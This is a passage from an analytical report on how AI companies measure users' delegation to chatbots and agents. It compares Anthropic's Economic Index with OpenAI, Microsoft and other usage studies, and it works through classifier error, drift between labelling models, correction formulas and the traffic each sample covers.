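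The share of messages labeled "doing" can also miss delegation phrased as a question. A manager who asks which of two applicants to hire, and follows the answer without thinking it over, has delegated an important decision to the AI. OpenAI's prompt would probably label the message "asking" because it seeks advice for a decision.

An independent study with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), deals with part of the problem. It collected conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, labelled each message by intent and gave each conversation the most common label among its messages. With this method, the doing share in the letter example would stay at 50% when the model improved instead of falling, but it still wouldn't show that people had begun to accept the first draft. The study borrowed Anthropic's categories for work, coursework and personal use,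 but not its five collaboration labels.

### Microsoft's goals and actions

In *Working with AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) looked separately at what the user wants to accomplish and what the AI does to help. They analysed about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and the other half were conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. A model compared the user's goal and the AI's actions in each conversation with 332 work activities from O\*NET, the jobs database that Anthropic also uses.

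When a chatbot corrects the spelling in a research paper at a user's request, the user's goal and the AI's action are both editing. They differ when someone asks for help with a faulty computer, because the user is solving a computer problem while the AI is advising on technology. In 40% of conversations, the user's goals and the AI's actions had no activity in common.

A match, where the AI does what the user set out to do, may be delegation, but it doesn't show how closely anyone supervises. The owner of the research paper may check every correction. Tomlinson and colleagues do use the two sides to predict which occupations will hand tasks over to AI, and media and financial work lean toward doing so. But they warn against reading their split as a forecast of automation and augmentation in the job market. Cash machines took over a core task of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers rose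 because banks opened more branches.

Three of the researchers checked the labels by hand on 195 conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.51 between people and about 0.40 between people and the model. Raw agreement was well over 90%, but that is easy to achieve when most activities plainly don't apply, since two people who each pick 5% of the activities at random will agree about 90% of the time. On a similar task, two annotators in OpenAI's 2025 study had a kappa of only 0.27. None of these scores measures agreement on the asking and doing labels.

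Bing Copilot users took on a wider range of tasks over the nine months, but the data end before Anthropic's first sample. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers some of the same months as the Index. It uses 5.3 million prompts sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for office workers, from June to September 2025. The share of prompts that sought information fell by 5%, with a relative shift towards writing and communication. The researchers caution that people may have looked up just as much as before while using the assistant more for other tasks.

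Even if office workers did move towards writing, they weren't necessarily delegating more. In Counts and colleagues' February 2026 sample, almost a quarter of all use was editing text, much of which would probably count as augmentation under Anthropic's scheme. They also describe Copilot's role as generally assistive.

Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) argues that AI is moving from single tasks to entire workflows. It reports that analysis makes up 29% of tasks when it is a standalone task and 49% when Microsoft includes multi-step workflows. These figures appear to count the same use in two ways, so the difference is weak evidence of a change over time.

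### Agents and tokens

The strongest evidence of growing delegation comes from OpenAI's data on Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. By 11 June, Codex produced 99.8% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output for OpenAI's own staff, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The share was 63.3% for business customers and 16.5% for individuals.

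A token share gives most weight to the heaviest users. Fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but it produced about a sixth of the combined output of all individual users. Among engineers at business customers, Codex accounted for 88.3% of all tokens but 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. Agents can therefore produce most of a company's AI output while most of its employees rarely use one.

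The product a person uses is also an imperfect guide to whether the AI system is acting as an agent, because some people only talk to Codex and some have ChatGPT carry out actions. About 60% of Codex turns (a turn is one request and the AI's response) used an external tool, such as a program that edits files, compared with 22% of ChatGPT turns.

Johnston and colleagues also had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one task estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Heavier use alone would raise this share, because people who send more requests have more chances to include a long one. But if long tasks had stayed equally common among requests, users would have needed to send about 14 times as many requests to produce the whole rise, so tasks probably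 also got longer.

First requests were more than twice as likely as fourth requests to involve over an hour of human work. People seem to hand over a large piece of work and then ask for smaller refinements. Anthropic's classifier might label such a session as "task iteration", since most of the person's messages refine the result. The session would then count as augmentation, even if the AI did a day's worth of human work in response to the first message.

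Few users outside OpenAI ran many agents at once. In the week before 11 June, about two-thirds of outside users never had two Codex tasks running at the same time. At OpenAI, by contrast, 28.6% of staff had five or more running at some point. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI is an unusually favourable setting, where employees can use as much AI as they like.

Large customers seem to have switched to agents late and quickly. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that the output of ChatGPT Enterprise customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Over the study period, ChatGPT produced the overwhelming majority of that output, rather than the agent Codex. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex produced 64% of output by June 2026.

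Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has published two studies of its agents, both of which Johnston and colleagues summarise. The first found that people used its browser agent for many purposes, including shopping, travel and study. The second compared Perplexity's search product with Computer, a more autonomous product, on matched tasks. Computer did substantially more of the work, and people attempted a wider range of tasks with it. This comparison is useful evidence that the choice of product affects how much people delegate, because it holds the task roughly constant, but it doesn't show whether delegation is rising.

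OpenRouter passes requests on to models from many companies. Its study, *State of AI* (2026), covers 100 trillion tokens. Half of OpenRouter's usage is in the US, according to Stein. OpenRouter sorts prompts by subject, but these categories begin only in May 2025, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter's data. A prompt about programming could come from a student with a question or from an agent halfway through a job, so the subject reveals little about delegation.

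### One email in seven sets of data

The table shows how each source would probably count an email that the shop owner asks an AI to write. In one case she accepts the first version, and in the other she asks for two changes.

| Data | What it counts | First version accepted | Two changes requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Index | Whole conversations | Directive (automation) | Task iteration (augmentation) |
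| OpenAI's ChatGPT data | Messages | Doing | Doing, three times |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | The user's goal and the AI's action | A writing or communication activity on both sides | The same |
| Counts and colleagues | One prompt per conversation, chosen at random | Content generation | Content generation or refinement, depending on the prompt |
| Johnston and colleagues | Tokens, by product | Agentic if she uses Codex | The same, with more tokens |
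| Perplexity's studies | Use of its agents | Included if she uses an agent | The same |
| OpenRouter's data | Tokens, by subject | Tokens under the email's subject | The same, with more tokens |

Only Anthropic's scheme moves the email from one side of its main division to the other when she asks for changes.

### Do the trends agree?

Claude and ChatGPT usage appear to have moved in opposite directions in the first half of 2025. The automation share on Claude.ai rose eight percentage points between December 2024 and August 2025, while doing fell relative to asking on ChatGPT in the year to mid-2025. The two user bases may have changed differently, since personal use of ChatGPT was growing especially fast. Or better models may have reduced the need for corrections, which would lower the doing share and raise the automation share, as in the letter example. The published figures aren't enough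 to distinguish these explanations.

Microsoft's data come closer to agreeing with Anthropic's. Office workers moved from looking things up to producing text between June and September 2025, and automation on Claude.ai peaked in August. But Anthropic published no sample between March and August, so most of the rise in automation may have come before Microsoft's series began.

The later fall on Claude.ai has no clear match in other companies' data. ChatGPT Enterprise's output grew rapidly over the same months, but a firm can send seven times as many requests without changing its automation share. Codex users were sending longer tasks from December, but they were different people using a different product.

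OpenAI and Anthropic moved together most clearly in their own staff's use of agents. Codex had almost entirely replaced ChatGPT at OpenAI by June 2026, and Anthropic's employees were also relying heavily on agents by August. Stein's download figures suggest that agents outside these companies were also gaining more power to act. Yet the automation share on Claude.ai fell by one percentage point between November 2025 and February 2026, just as the number of Codex users was starting to grow quickly. A safety team that watched only the chat figures could have missed the growth in agents.

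If two companies' automation shares rose together under the same definition, a Claude advertisement or a change to Anthropic's classifier would be a less likely explanation, because neither should have much effect on ChatGPT's figures. School holidays or similar updates to the companies' labelling models could still move both sets of figures the same way. A shared rise would support the first step in the argument, that people are handing over more whole tasks, but it would not show whether anyone reviews the results.

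Disagreement between the companies' data is hard to interpret because each company uses its own labels. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their labeling prompts, so researchers could run both on the same donated conversations from each product. If automation on ChatGPT rose in early 2025 under Anthropic's prompt, the disagreement would come mainly from the labels. If it fell, that would mean people were using the two products in increasingly different ways.

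## How much of the change is classifier error?

Classifier error could account for about half of the rise in the automation share up to August 2025, and for all of the fall between August and November. Anthropic changed the labelling model before the August sample and again before the November sample. When two of its models labelled the same August conversations, the automation shares they produced differed by four percentage points, which is as large as the whole fall.

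Sampling error is negligible by comparison, at about a tenth of a percentage point. A larger sample would not reduce classifier error, because a classifier that mislabels one conversation in ten would mislabel the additional conversations at the same rate.

### The check on 150 conversations

Anthropic has published one human check of the five collaboration labels. Handa and colleagues took 150 Claude.ai conversations on which users had sent feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy allows its researchers to read those. Human raters judged that the classifier had chosen the best label for 136 of the 150 (90.7%), with a 95% interval of about 85% to 94%.

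That is a good result for a task with so many borderline cases, but the raters were judging labels the classifier had already chosen. They would probably have agreed with it less often if they had labelled the conversations without seeing its answers. Someone who sees "validation" attached to a request to check and correct a cover letter may well accept it, even if they would have chosen "directive" themselves.

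The sample was also unusual because it came from people who sent feedback, who may be especially pleased or annoyed. Handa and colleagues acknowledged that these conversations probably differ from ordinary use, but thought they were a better test than public collections of chats. All 150 conversations came from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, so the check gives no direct evidence about API requests. It was also done before long sessions with agents became common.

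The most important missing information is a confusion matrix, a table showing which labels the classifier mistook for which. The raters disagreed with 14 labels. If the classifier had confused directive conversations with feedback loops in all 14, the automation share would still have been right, because both labels count as automation. If all 14 were collaborative conversations labelled as automation, the share in the sample would have been 9.3 points too high, and if all 14 were automation labelled as collaborative, it would have been 9.3 points too low. Applying those extremes to the first published sample, which had an automation share of 41%, gives a true share between about 32% and 50%.

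The real error is probably well inside that range, since some mistakes would cancel out and others would not switch a label between automation and augmentation. Broad labels also tend to be more reliable than narrow ones. When Handa and colleagues checked the classifier's choice of occupational task, raters accepted 95.3% of its choices among the 12 broadest groups and 86% of its choices among individual tasks.

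Anthropic has since tested other classifiers, but less strictly. For the January 2026 edition, it compared its new measures, including the AI autonomy score, with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of feedback conversations. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. It mainly tested for "directional accuracy", meaning that a higher score should usually indicate more of the quality being measured. That standard is reasonable for ranking tasks but too loose for deciding whether a share has moved by four points.

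### How to correct a share for known errors

If researchers know how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can work back from the observed share to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

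The observed share is the fraction of conversations that the classifier labels as automation. The true share is the fraction that are truly automated, meaning that careful human raters would call them automation. Sensitivity is the fraction of truly automated conversations that the classifier labels as automation. Specificity is the fraction of all other conversations that it correctly does not label as automation.

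*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by adding up the correct and incorrect labels. Suppose 400 of 1,000 conversations are truly automation, sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity is 0.87. The classifier finds 380 of the 400 and mislabels 13% of the other 600, or 78, as automation. The observed share is therefore 45.8% instead of 40%. Putting 0.458 into the formula gives 0.328 / 0.82 = 0.40, the true share.

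Nobody has published the sensitivity or specificity of Anthropic's classifier, so the next table applies three sets of assumed values to the automation shares for December 2024 and August 2025, as if the same classifier had labelled both samples.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share when 41% is observed | True share when 49% is observed | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.907 | 0.907 | 38.9% | 48.8% | 9.8 points |
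| 0.95 | 0.87 | 34.1% | 43.9% | 9.8 points |
| 0.87 | 0.95 | 43.9% | 53.7% | 9.8 points |

In the top row, the classifier is equally good at recognising both kinds of conversation, and its errors move the observed share towards 50%. If 389 of 1,000 conversations are truly automation, the classifier misses about 36 of them but wrongly adds about 57 of the other 611, so it reports 410. The two kinds of mistake come closer to cancelling out as the true share approaches 50%, so a true rise of almost ten points looks like a rise of eight.

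The other two rows show the effect of a classifier biased in one direction. An observed share of 49% could mean a true share of 44% if the classifier labels too many conversations as automation, or 54% if it labels too few. The rise is nearly the same size in either case, so a classifier with consistent errors can be badly wrong about the level and still give the right direction of change.

A change of classifier removes that protection. Suppose the classifier in the bottom row labelled the first sample and gave 41%, and the one in the middle row labelled the August sample and gave 49%. The true share would be 43.9% both times, so the entire eight-point rise would be classifier drift, a change in the labels caused by a new labelling model or prompt. Both classifiers would correctly classify about 91% of conversations as automation or augmentation, so a check that reported only overall agreement,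 as the one on 150 conversations did, could not distinguish them.

These numbers are illustrations, because the formula needs error rates for two groups and 90.7% is the rate of agreement on five labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for faults in customer-service style transactions, has a similar mismatch. It measured how many patterns of fault a judge caught, but the formula needs the fraction of faulty turns the judge caught. It therefore treats its corrected figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

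Even with the right kind of error rates, 150 conversations would be too few to correct the level of the automation share precisely. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a margin of error that includes uncertainty about the classifier as well as sampling error. If the 150 conversations were split evenly between automation and everything else, with about 90.7% agreement in each group, the corrected share would have a margin of about six percentage points either way, roughly 60 times the sampling error. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 1,200 checked conversations.

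The change between two samples is easier to estimate if the same classifier labels both with the same error rates. Most of the uncertainty then affects both samples equally and cancels out. Under the same assumptions, an observed rise of eight points would correspond to a true rise of roughly nine to eleven points.

### The models that labelled the Index

Anthropic has used different models to classify different samples. Appel and colleagues report in a footnote that Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled the February and March 2025 sample and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the August one. Because the switch complicated the comparison, they also ran Sonnet 3.7 on the August data. Anthropic then used Sonnet 4.5 for the November sample. An older model presumably labelled the first sample, since Anthropic published those results before it released Sonnet 3.7.

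| Sample from Claude.ai | Labelling model | Automation share |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Probably older than Sonnet 3.7 | 41% |
| August 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 45% |
| August 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 49% |
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |

All four figures appear to be percentages of all sampled conversations, including unlabelled ones. On that basis, the published rise from December to August was eight points with Sonnet 4 and four points with Sonnet 3.7.

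The four-point figure still compares labels from two different models, so it isn't a clean estimate of the true rise either. The fairest comparison is between the February–March sample and the August rerun, since Sonnet 3.7 labelled both. Appel and colleagues wrote that directive interactions were "still rising significantly" in the rerun. They reported its automation share but not its directive share, so it is unclear how much of the twelve-point rise in directive conversations would remain if the same model labelled both samples.

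They also argued that the rise was genuine because it appeared across a wide range of occupations. That is a good answer to the objection that people had simply started bringing Claude more of the tasks they usually delegate, but it doesn't help much against classifier drift. A new model that was slightly more likely to classify any conversation as directive would also raise the share across occupations. The rerun is much better evidence, and it supports a smaller rise than the headline figure.

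The fall in November is more doubtful. Anthropic mentioned the switch to Sonnet 4.5 in a footnote to the January 2026 edition and wrote that differences between labelling models "tend to be modest". A four-point difference may be modest relative to a share of 49%, but it is as large as the fall.

Rerunning the August sample with Sonnet 4.5 would show how much of the fall in the automation share was real. If Sonnet 4.5 labeled 45% of the sample as automation, as Sonnet 3.7 did, there was no fall. If it labeled 49%, the published fall is correct. If it labels more conversations as automation than Sonnet 4 does, and the result was 51%, the true fall was larger than published. The published figures are consistent with all three results.

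The individual labels provide a little more evidence. The directive share fell seven points between August and November, which is more than the four-point gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. But feedback loops, which also count as automation, rose from about 10% to about 13%, offsetting nearly half of that decline. A classifier that separated these two labels differently could produce the same pattern without much effect on the automation total. The gap between models could therefore be wider for the directive share than for the automation share.

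A new classifier model could answer "None" more or less often than the old one, but this can explain no more than about one percentage point of the change. The unlabelled share on Claude.ai fell only from 3.9% to 3.0% between August and November.

The one-point fall from November to February is even smaller, and a very small drift in the classifier could produce or hide a change of that size. The published figure is best treated as showing no change in how much people delegated that winter.

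Drift matters much less for comparisons within one sample. In February 2026, automation was about eight points lower among people who had used Claude for at least six months than among newer users, and a change of model between editions can't explain that gap. In November, automation was about 75% on the API and 45% on Claude.ai, a gap so large that classifier error is even less likely to explain it. If the true API share were only 45%, the classifier would have had to mislabel more than half of the non-automated API requests as automation, even if it recognised every automated one. That can't be ruled out, because nobody outside Anthropic has checked the data, but it would be far worse than the classifier's performance on chats.

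Classifier error is harder to rule out for the sharp fall on the API in February, which Anthropic reported in the March 2026 edition. Even if the classifier worked well on earlier requests, it may have been less accurate once Claude Code was sending more fragments of larger tasks.

### Research on errors in AI labels

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label text, and they face the same problem. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often such labels lead to wrong conclusions. ("Hacking" here means manipulating statistics, not breaking into computers.) They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos are further right on economics than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions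 with those from human labels.

The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models did so for about half. The most common error was missing a real difference, but sometimes the labels produced a false one or reversed the direction of a real one. The risk varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models classifying ideology or the framing of an issue. Judging how a person works with an AI is probably closer to the second group, since it depends on interpreting what the person is trying to do.

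Better models reduced the risk, but accuracy explained surprisingly little of it. Among the factors Baumann and colleagues identified, the nature of the task accounted for 21% of the explained variation, the model's performance for 8% and the choice of prompt for less than 1%. A more carefully worded prompt is therefore unlikely to settle the doubts about the Index. The risk was also no lower on tasks where human labellers agreed with one another.

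A researcher could easily manipulate the results by choosing among the models and a handful of reworded prompts. This could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no true difference existed, and could make 68.3% of the true differences appear reversed. There is no sign that Anthropic chose its classifiers this way. It published the original prompt and reported a rerun that weakened its main finding, which is the kind of openness that Baumann and colleagues recommend. Their result is still a reason for some caution about a single series based on one choice of model.

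The 31% figure doesn't apply directly to the Index because it concerns tests of whether a difference is statistically significant. The risk approached 70% for results close to the usual threshold. A four-point change in the Index would pass any such test, even if a new classifier had caused all of it. Larger differences are still more reliable, which is a reason to trust the 30-point gap between surfaces more than a change of one or four points.

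Using the same classifier for every sample would not remove all the risk of mistaking classifier error for real change, because the classifier's error rates can depend on what it is labelling. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two other models' answers to exam questions. The study measured each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the denominator of the correction formula. This is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. In biology, one judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. Correcting both sets of marks with the same error rates could lead to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

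Something similar could happen to the Index when the conversations change. Suppose 45% of conversations are truly automation in two samples, and the classifier's specificity is 0.90 in both. In the second sample, more of the delegated work comes in long conversations that look like task iteration, so sensitivity drops from 0.95 to 0.85. The observed automation share falls from 48.3% to 43.8%, although the true share and the classifier haven't changed.

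Anthropic's classifier is probably much less fragile than Fiedler's worst case. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.907, it scores 0.81 on his measure, and the formula magnifies any mistake in the error rates by a factor of only about 1.2, compared with about 11 at a score of 0.09. The bigger concern is that the only published agreement figure comes from chats at the beginning of the series.

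### Separating drift from real change

The simplest remedy is to freeze the classifier by using the same model and prompt for every sample. Any remaining change then has to come from the conversations. Anthropic could publish the frozen series beside a second one from its best current model, giving readers both a consistent series and a more accurate one. Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2024 that Clio cost $49 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, labelling another million would cost about $490, though a larger model would cost more.

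A frozen classifier becomes less suitable as the way people use AI changes. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic described classifying Claude's work as a "moving target", partly because AI systems may increasingly interact with one another in ways that simple classifiers can't capture. An old model could label new kinds of sessions consistently but incorrectly.

When Anthropic changes the classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same conversations. Statisticians use this kind of overlap to join two versions of a price index. If Sonnet 4 gives 49% for August and Sonnet 4.5 gives 47%, then two points of the published fall from 49% to 45% in November come from the switch and two from changes in the conversations. Appel and colleagues did this for one switch. A fuller comparison would show how many conversations moved between each pair of labels, because large movements can cancel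 out and leave the total stable. Fiedler notes that guidance for practitioners already recommends rerunning a judge on the same human-labelled examples whenever the judge changes.

An overlap can show that two classifiers differ, but not which is more accurate. To find that out, Anthropic would need a blind audit in which at least two people label conversations without seeing the classifier's labels or each other's. The results should include the full confusion matrix, with separate figures for chats, agent sessions and API requests. How often the raters agree would also show how much of the apparent error comes from definitions that reasonable people interpret differently.

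Researchers can combine such an audit with the much larger set of machine labels through a method known as prediction-powered inference. The version that Fiedler describes works like this:

estimate = human share in the audit + λ × (classifier's share in the full sample − classifier's share in the audit)

Suppose raters label 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and find that 46% are automation. The classifier labels 48% of the same 1,000 as automation, and 49% of the full million. By chance, the sample contains slightly too few conversations that the classifier calls automation, so the method adjusts the raters' figure upwards. The weight λ sets the size of the adjustment, and researchers choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. The estimate is 47% when λ is 1, which adds the full one-point difference, and 46% when λ is 0, which ignores the classifier's labels.

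If the classifier agrees with people about 91% of the time, this estimate has a margin of error of about two points, compared with about three for the human labels alone. The difference between two editions, each with its own audit of 1,000 conversations, would have a margin of a little under three points. Comparing them would detect a true fall of four points in most cases, but a one-point fall would be too small to detect.

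The two corrections need different kinds of human labels. Lee and colleagues favour the 1978 formula because it can remain accurate even when the audited conversations are not typical, as long as the classifier's error rates depend only on the true label. Fiedler's results show how inaccurate the formula can be when the error rates depend on anything else. Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption but requires new human labels from each population researchers want to measure. Claude's users and products change between editions of the Index, so a new audit for each edition would be safer.

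Statistical correction also makes real effects easier to miss. Baumann and colleagues found that it brought false positives down to the expected rate but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and machine labels were mixed without correction. With proper correction, the Index would probably show fewer rises and falls, and more of its results would be inconclusive.

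Privacy is the main practical obstacle to a random audit, because people would have to read randomly chosen conversations. The 150 conversations in the original check came from feedback for this reason. Anthropic could ask randomly selected users for permission, though those who agreed might differ from those who refused. It could also pay people to donate their conversations, which would let outside researchers label them.

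All of these methods work best when what they count is common. Automation makes up nearly half of conversations on Claude.ai, so a classifier with 90% specificity gives a usable estimate. Dangerous actions by agents are much rarer. If one conversation in 1,000 contained such an action, the same classifier would raise about 100 false alarms for every case it found. A classifier with low sensitivity misses real cases instead. In one batch of transactions in *Catching One in Five*, the AI judge reported no faults, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction formula could not recover any of them, because it never gives a result above zero when the observed share is zero.

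## Which traffic is counted?

The published automation shares cover consumer chats on Claude.ai and single requests sent through Anthropic's first-party API. They leave out chats on business plans and all use of Claude through other companies' clouds. The classifier labels whole conversations on Claude.ai but a single prompt and reply on the API, so the two shares would probably differ even if people delegated equally on both and the classifier made no errors.

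### What each sample includes

Anthropic has several times changed its sampling frame, the traffic from which it draws conversations. The table lists the frames for the main samples and for two separate studies of Claude Code.

| Data | Chat | API and agents |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Free and Pro plans | None |
| April 2025 (coding study) | Free and Pro plans, coding only | Claude Code sessions run through the first-party API |
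| August 2025 | Free and Pro plans | First-party API customers who make up about half of its use |
| November 2025 | Free, Pro and Max plans | First-party API |
| February 2026 | Claude.ai | First-party API, including Claude Code |
| Spring 2026 (June edition) | Chat and Cowork together | First-party API, with Claude Code in some comparisons |
| October 2025 to April 2026 (Claude Code study) | None | Interactive Claude Code sessions |

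Max, a more expensive plan for heavy users, first appeared in the chat sample in November 2025, when the automation share fell from 49% to 45%. Its inclusion probably explains little of that fall. If Max users supplied a tenth of the November conversations and everyone else stayed at 49%, the automation share among Max users would have had to be only 9% to bring the total down to 45%.

The August API sample is harder to judge because Appel and colleagues drew it from a pool of customers that accounted for about half of API use. If the other customers had an automation share of 50%, the share for the whole API would have been about 64% instead of 77%. The January 2026 edition describes its sample only as first-party API traffic, so the August and November figures may cover different sets of customers.

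Large companies are probably the biggest gap in the data. Anthropic explains in the March 2026 edition that "first-party" traffic excludes Claude models that customers reach through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud Vertex, and a company that already rents computing from Amazon or Google may well buy Claude there too. None of the chat samples up to November 2025 included the Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic's newest evidence about companies comes from interviews rather than sampled traffic. For *Working with AI*, which has the same title as Microsoft's study, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Researchers can learn from interviews how a company reorganises its work, but they can't calculate an automation share from them.

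The other important gap is in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but only sessions in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. It leaves out "headless" use, in which someone gives a single command and the agent runs without further conversation, although this use is directly relevant to concerns about unattended agents. It also excludes Claude Code inside other companies' code editors and inside automated software. Anthropic calls the excluded non-interactive use "a substantial share of activity" and plans to develop a way to measure it. Some of it may enter the API samples as separate requests, but there the classifier does not have access to the whole job.

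Anthropic has studied Cowork, its agent for office work, separately. In a sample of 1.2 million sessions, a third of Cowork use was for business processes and operations, such as combining scattered information into a report, according to *Anthropic推Claude Cowork AI 用户多用于业务辅助任务* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. The agent can continue a task after the user's computer or phone goes offline.

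### One prompt and one reply

Anthropic explained in the January 2026 edition that the classifier labels each API record separately because nothing links a request to earlier exchanges.

Suppose the shop owner writes to her supplier in an email program that uses Claude through the API. She asks for a letter, then a firmer opening, then a shorter ending. On Claude.ai this would be one conversation, which the classifier would probably label task iteration. In the API sample it becomes three unrelated records. In each, she gives an instruction and Claude carries it out, so the classifier could reasonably label all three directive. With those labels, the same work would give her an automation share of 0% on Claude.ai and 100% in the API sample.

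Some back-and-forth is still visible in the single-exchange format. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive and about 75% were automation, which leaves about 11% for feedback loops. A feedback loop takes at least two rounds, so the classifier must have inferred the earlier rounds from a single prompt, perhaps because the prompt contained an error message. It may recognise some requests for refinement in the same way. Anthropic could measure the remaining bias by cutting a sample of Claude.ai conversations into single exchanges and labelling the pieces. If 60% of the pieces were labelled automation, compared with 45% of whole conversations, the format would account for half of the 30-point gap between Claude.ai and the API.

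The format may also affect comparisons of task length and success. Anthropic estimated that the work in a typical API record would take a person 1.7 hours, compared with 3.1 hours for a Claude.ai conversation. It also estimated that Claude succeeded in 49% of API records and 67% of conversations, and suggested that conversations succeed more often because people can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. But if an API record contains only one step of a job, the job will look shorter than it was, and a step that failed may have succeeded on the next attempt.

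Short records are also harder to label. In August 2025, 11% of API records counted as neither automation nor augmentation, compared with 4% of Claude.ai conversations. Excluding these records raises the automation share from 77% to 87% for the API but only from 49% to 51% for Claude.ai, which widens the gap between them from 28 percentage points to about 35.

### Why 97% is not a share of use

Appel and colleagues also reported that automation outweighed augmentation in 97% of tasks on the API, compared with 47% on Claude.ai. Each task counts once, however many requests customers sent for it, and it counts as automation-dominant even if automation leads by one percentage point. The share of API use that was automated could therefore differ from 97%.

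The figure also depends on how the researchers handled small counts, which Anthropic withholds for privacy. For this calculation, they treated each withheld count as zero. Suppose a task has 60 API records, of which 25 are automated (20 directive and 5 feedback loops) and 35 are augmented (14 task iteration, 13 learning and 8 validation). If Anthropic withholds the count for any label with fewer than 15 records, only the directive count remains, and the researchers would count the task as having 20 automated records and no augmented ones.

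Zeros probably inflate the automation share on the API, though they could inflate the augmentation share in other cases. Most API records are directive, so the directive label is the most likely to reach the minimum, while the small amount of augmentation is spread over three labels. Common tasks have enough records to avoid this problem. The 97% is therefore probably somewhat too high, and the overall figure of 77% is a much better guide to how much API use was automated.

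### Conversations, calls, words or hours

The choice of unit matters more as agents take on longer jobs. In a typical Claude Code session, a person sends about four prompts, and each prompt triggers about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. In about 2% of sessions, the average prompt triggers more than 100 actions. Anthropic noted in the March 2026 edition that the Index labels each of the resulting API calls as a distinct task. One job can therefore count as one session or as dozens of API records.

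An invented example shows how much this can change the automation share. A programmer has nine chats with Claude in a day. In three she asks once and accepts the answer, and in each of the other six she sends three messages to refine a piece of writing. She also runs one Claude Code session with four prompts, which leads to 40 calls to the model. Claude writes 300 words in each chat reply and 2,400 words in response to each Claude Code prompt. Each chat reply takes 20 seconds, and the coding session takes an hour. The classifier labels the three short chats and the whole coding session as directive.

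| What is counted | Automation | Total | Automation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations and sessions | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Messages she sends | 7 | 25 | 28% |
| Calls to the model | 43 | 61 | 70% |
| Words Claude writes | 10,500 | 15,900 | 66% |
| Minutes Claude works | 61 | 67 | 91% |
| Users, by their most common type of conversation | 0 | 1 | 0% |

All six figures are correct. Counting conversations shows how often she chose to hand over a task, which is roughly what the first link in the argument requires. Counting calls or minutes better indicates how much Claude did as a result, and so how many chances it had to make a mistake. If she gave Claude Code a job twice as long the next day, the share by conversation would stay at 40% while the share by minutes rose.

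Measures based on hours need particular care. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but this is the time the agent is running, not the time a person is typing or watching. Wilmers and colleagues found a ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour at Anthropic. This ratio also describes how much work agents do, and a few long jobs could account for much of that work.

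Heavy users can also dominate a count of conversations. Appel and colleagues sampled conversations, so one person could appear several times, but they noted that earlier work had found similar results when sampling by user. This suggests that heavy users don't distort the chat results much, but that may not hold for the API, where one customer's software can send a very large number of requests.

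The survey in the June 2026 edition comes closest to counting people. Anthropic took up to 20 sessions from each respondent, left out anyone with fewer than five, and calculated each person's automation share. It drew the sessions from Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code in proportion to how much the person used each. A respondent who moved from chat to Claude Code could therefore get a higher automation share without becoming more willing to delegate a given task in either product.

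### Coding on two surfaces

The best early comparison between chat and an agent is Anthropic's (2025) study of software development. It covered 500,000 coding interactions from 6 to 13 April 2025, split between Claude.ai and Claude Code. Anthropic applied the same five collaboration labels to both.

| Label | Claude.ai | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| Feedback loop | 21.3% | 35.8% |
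| **Total automation** | **49%** | **79%** |

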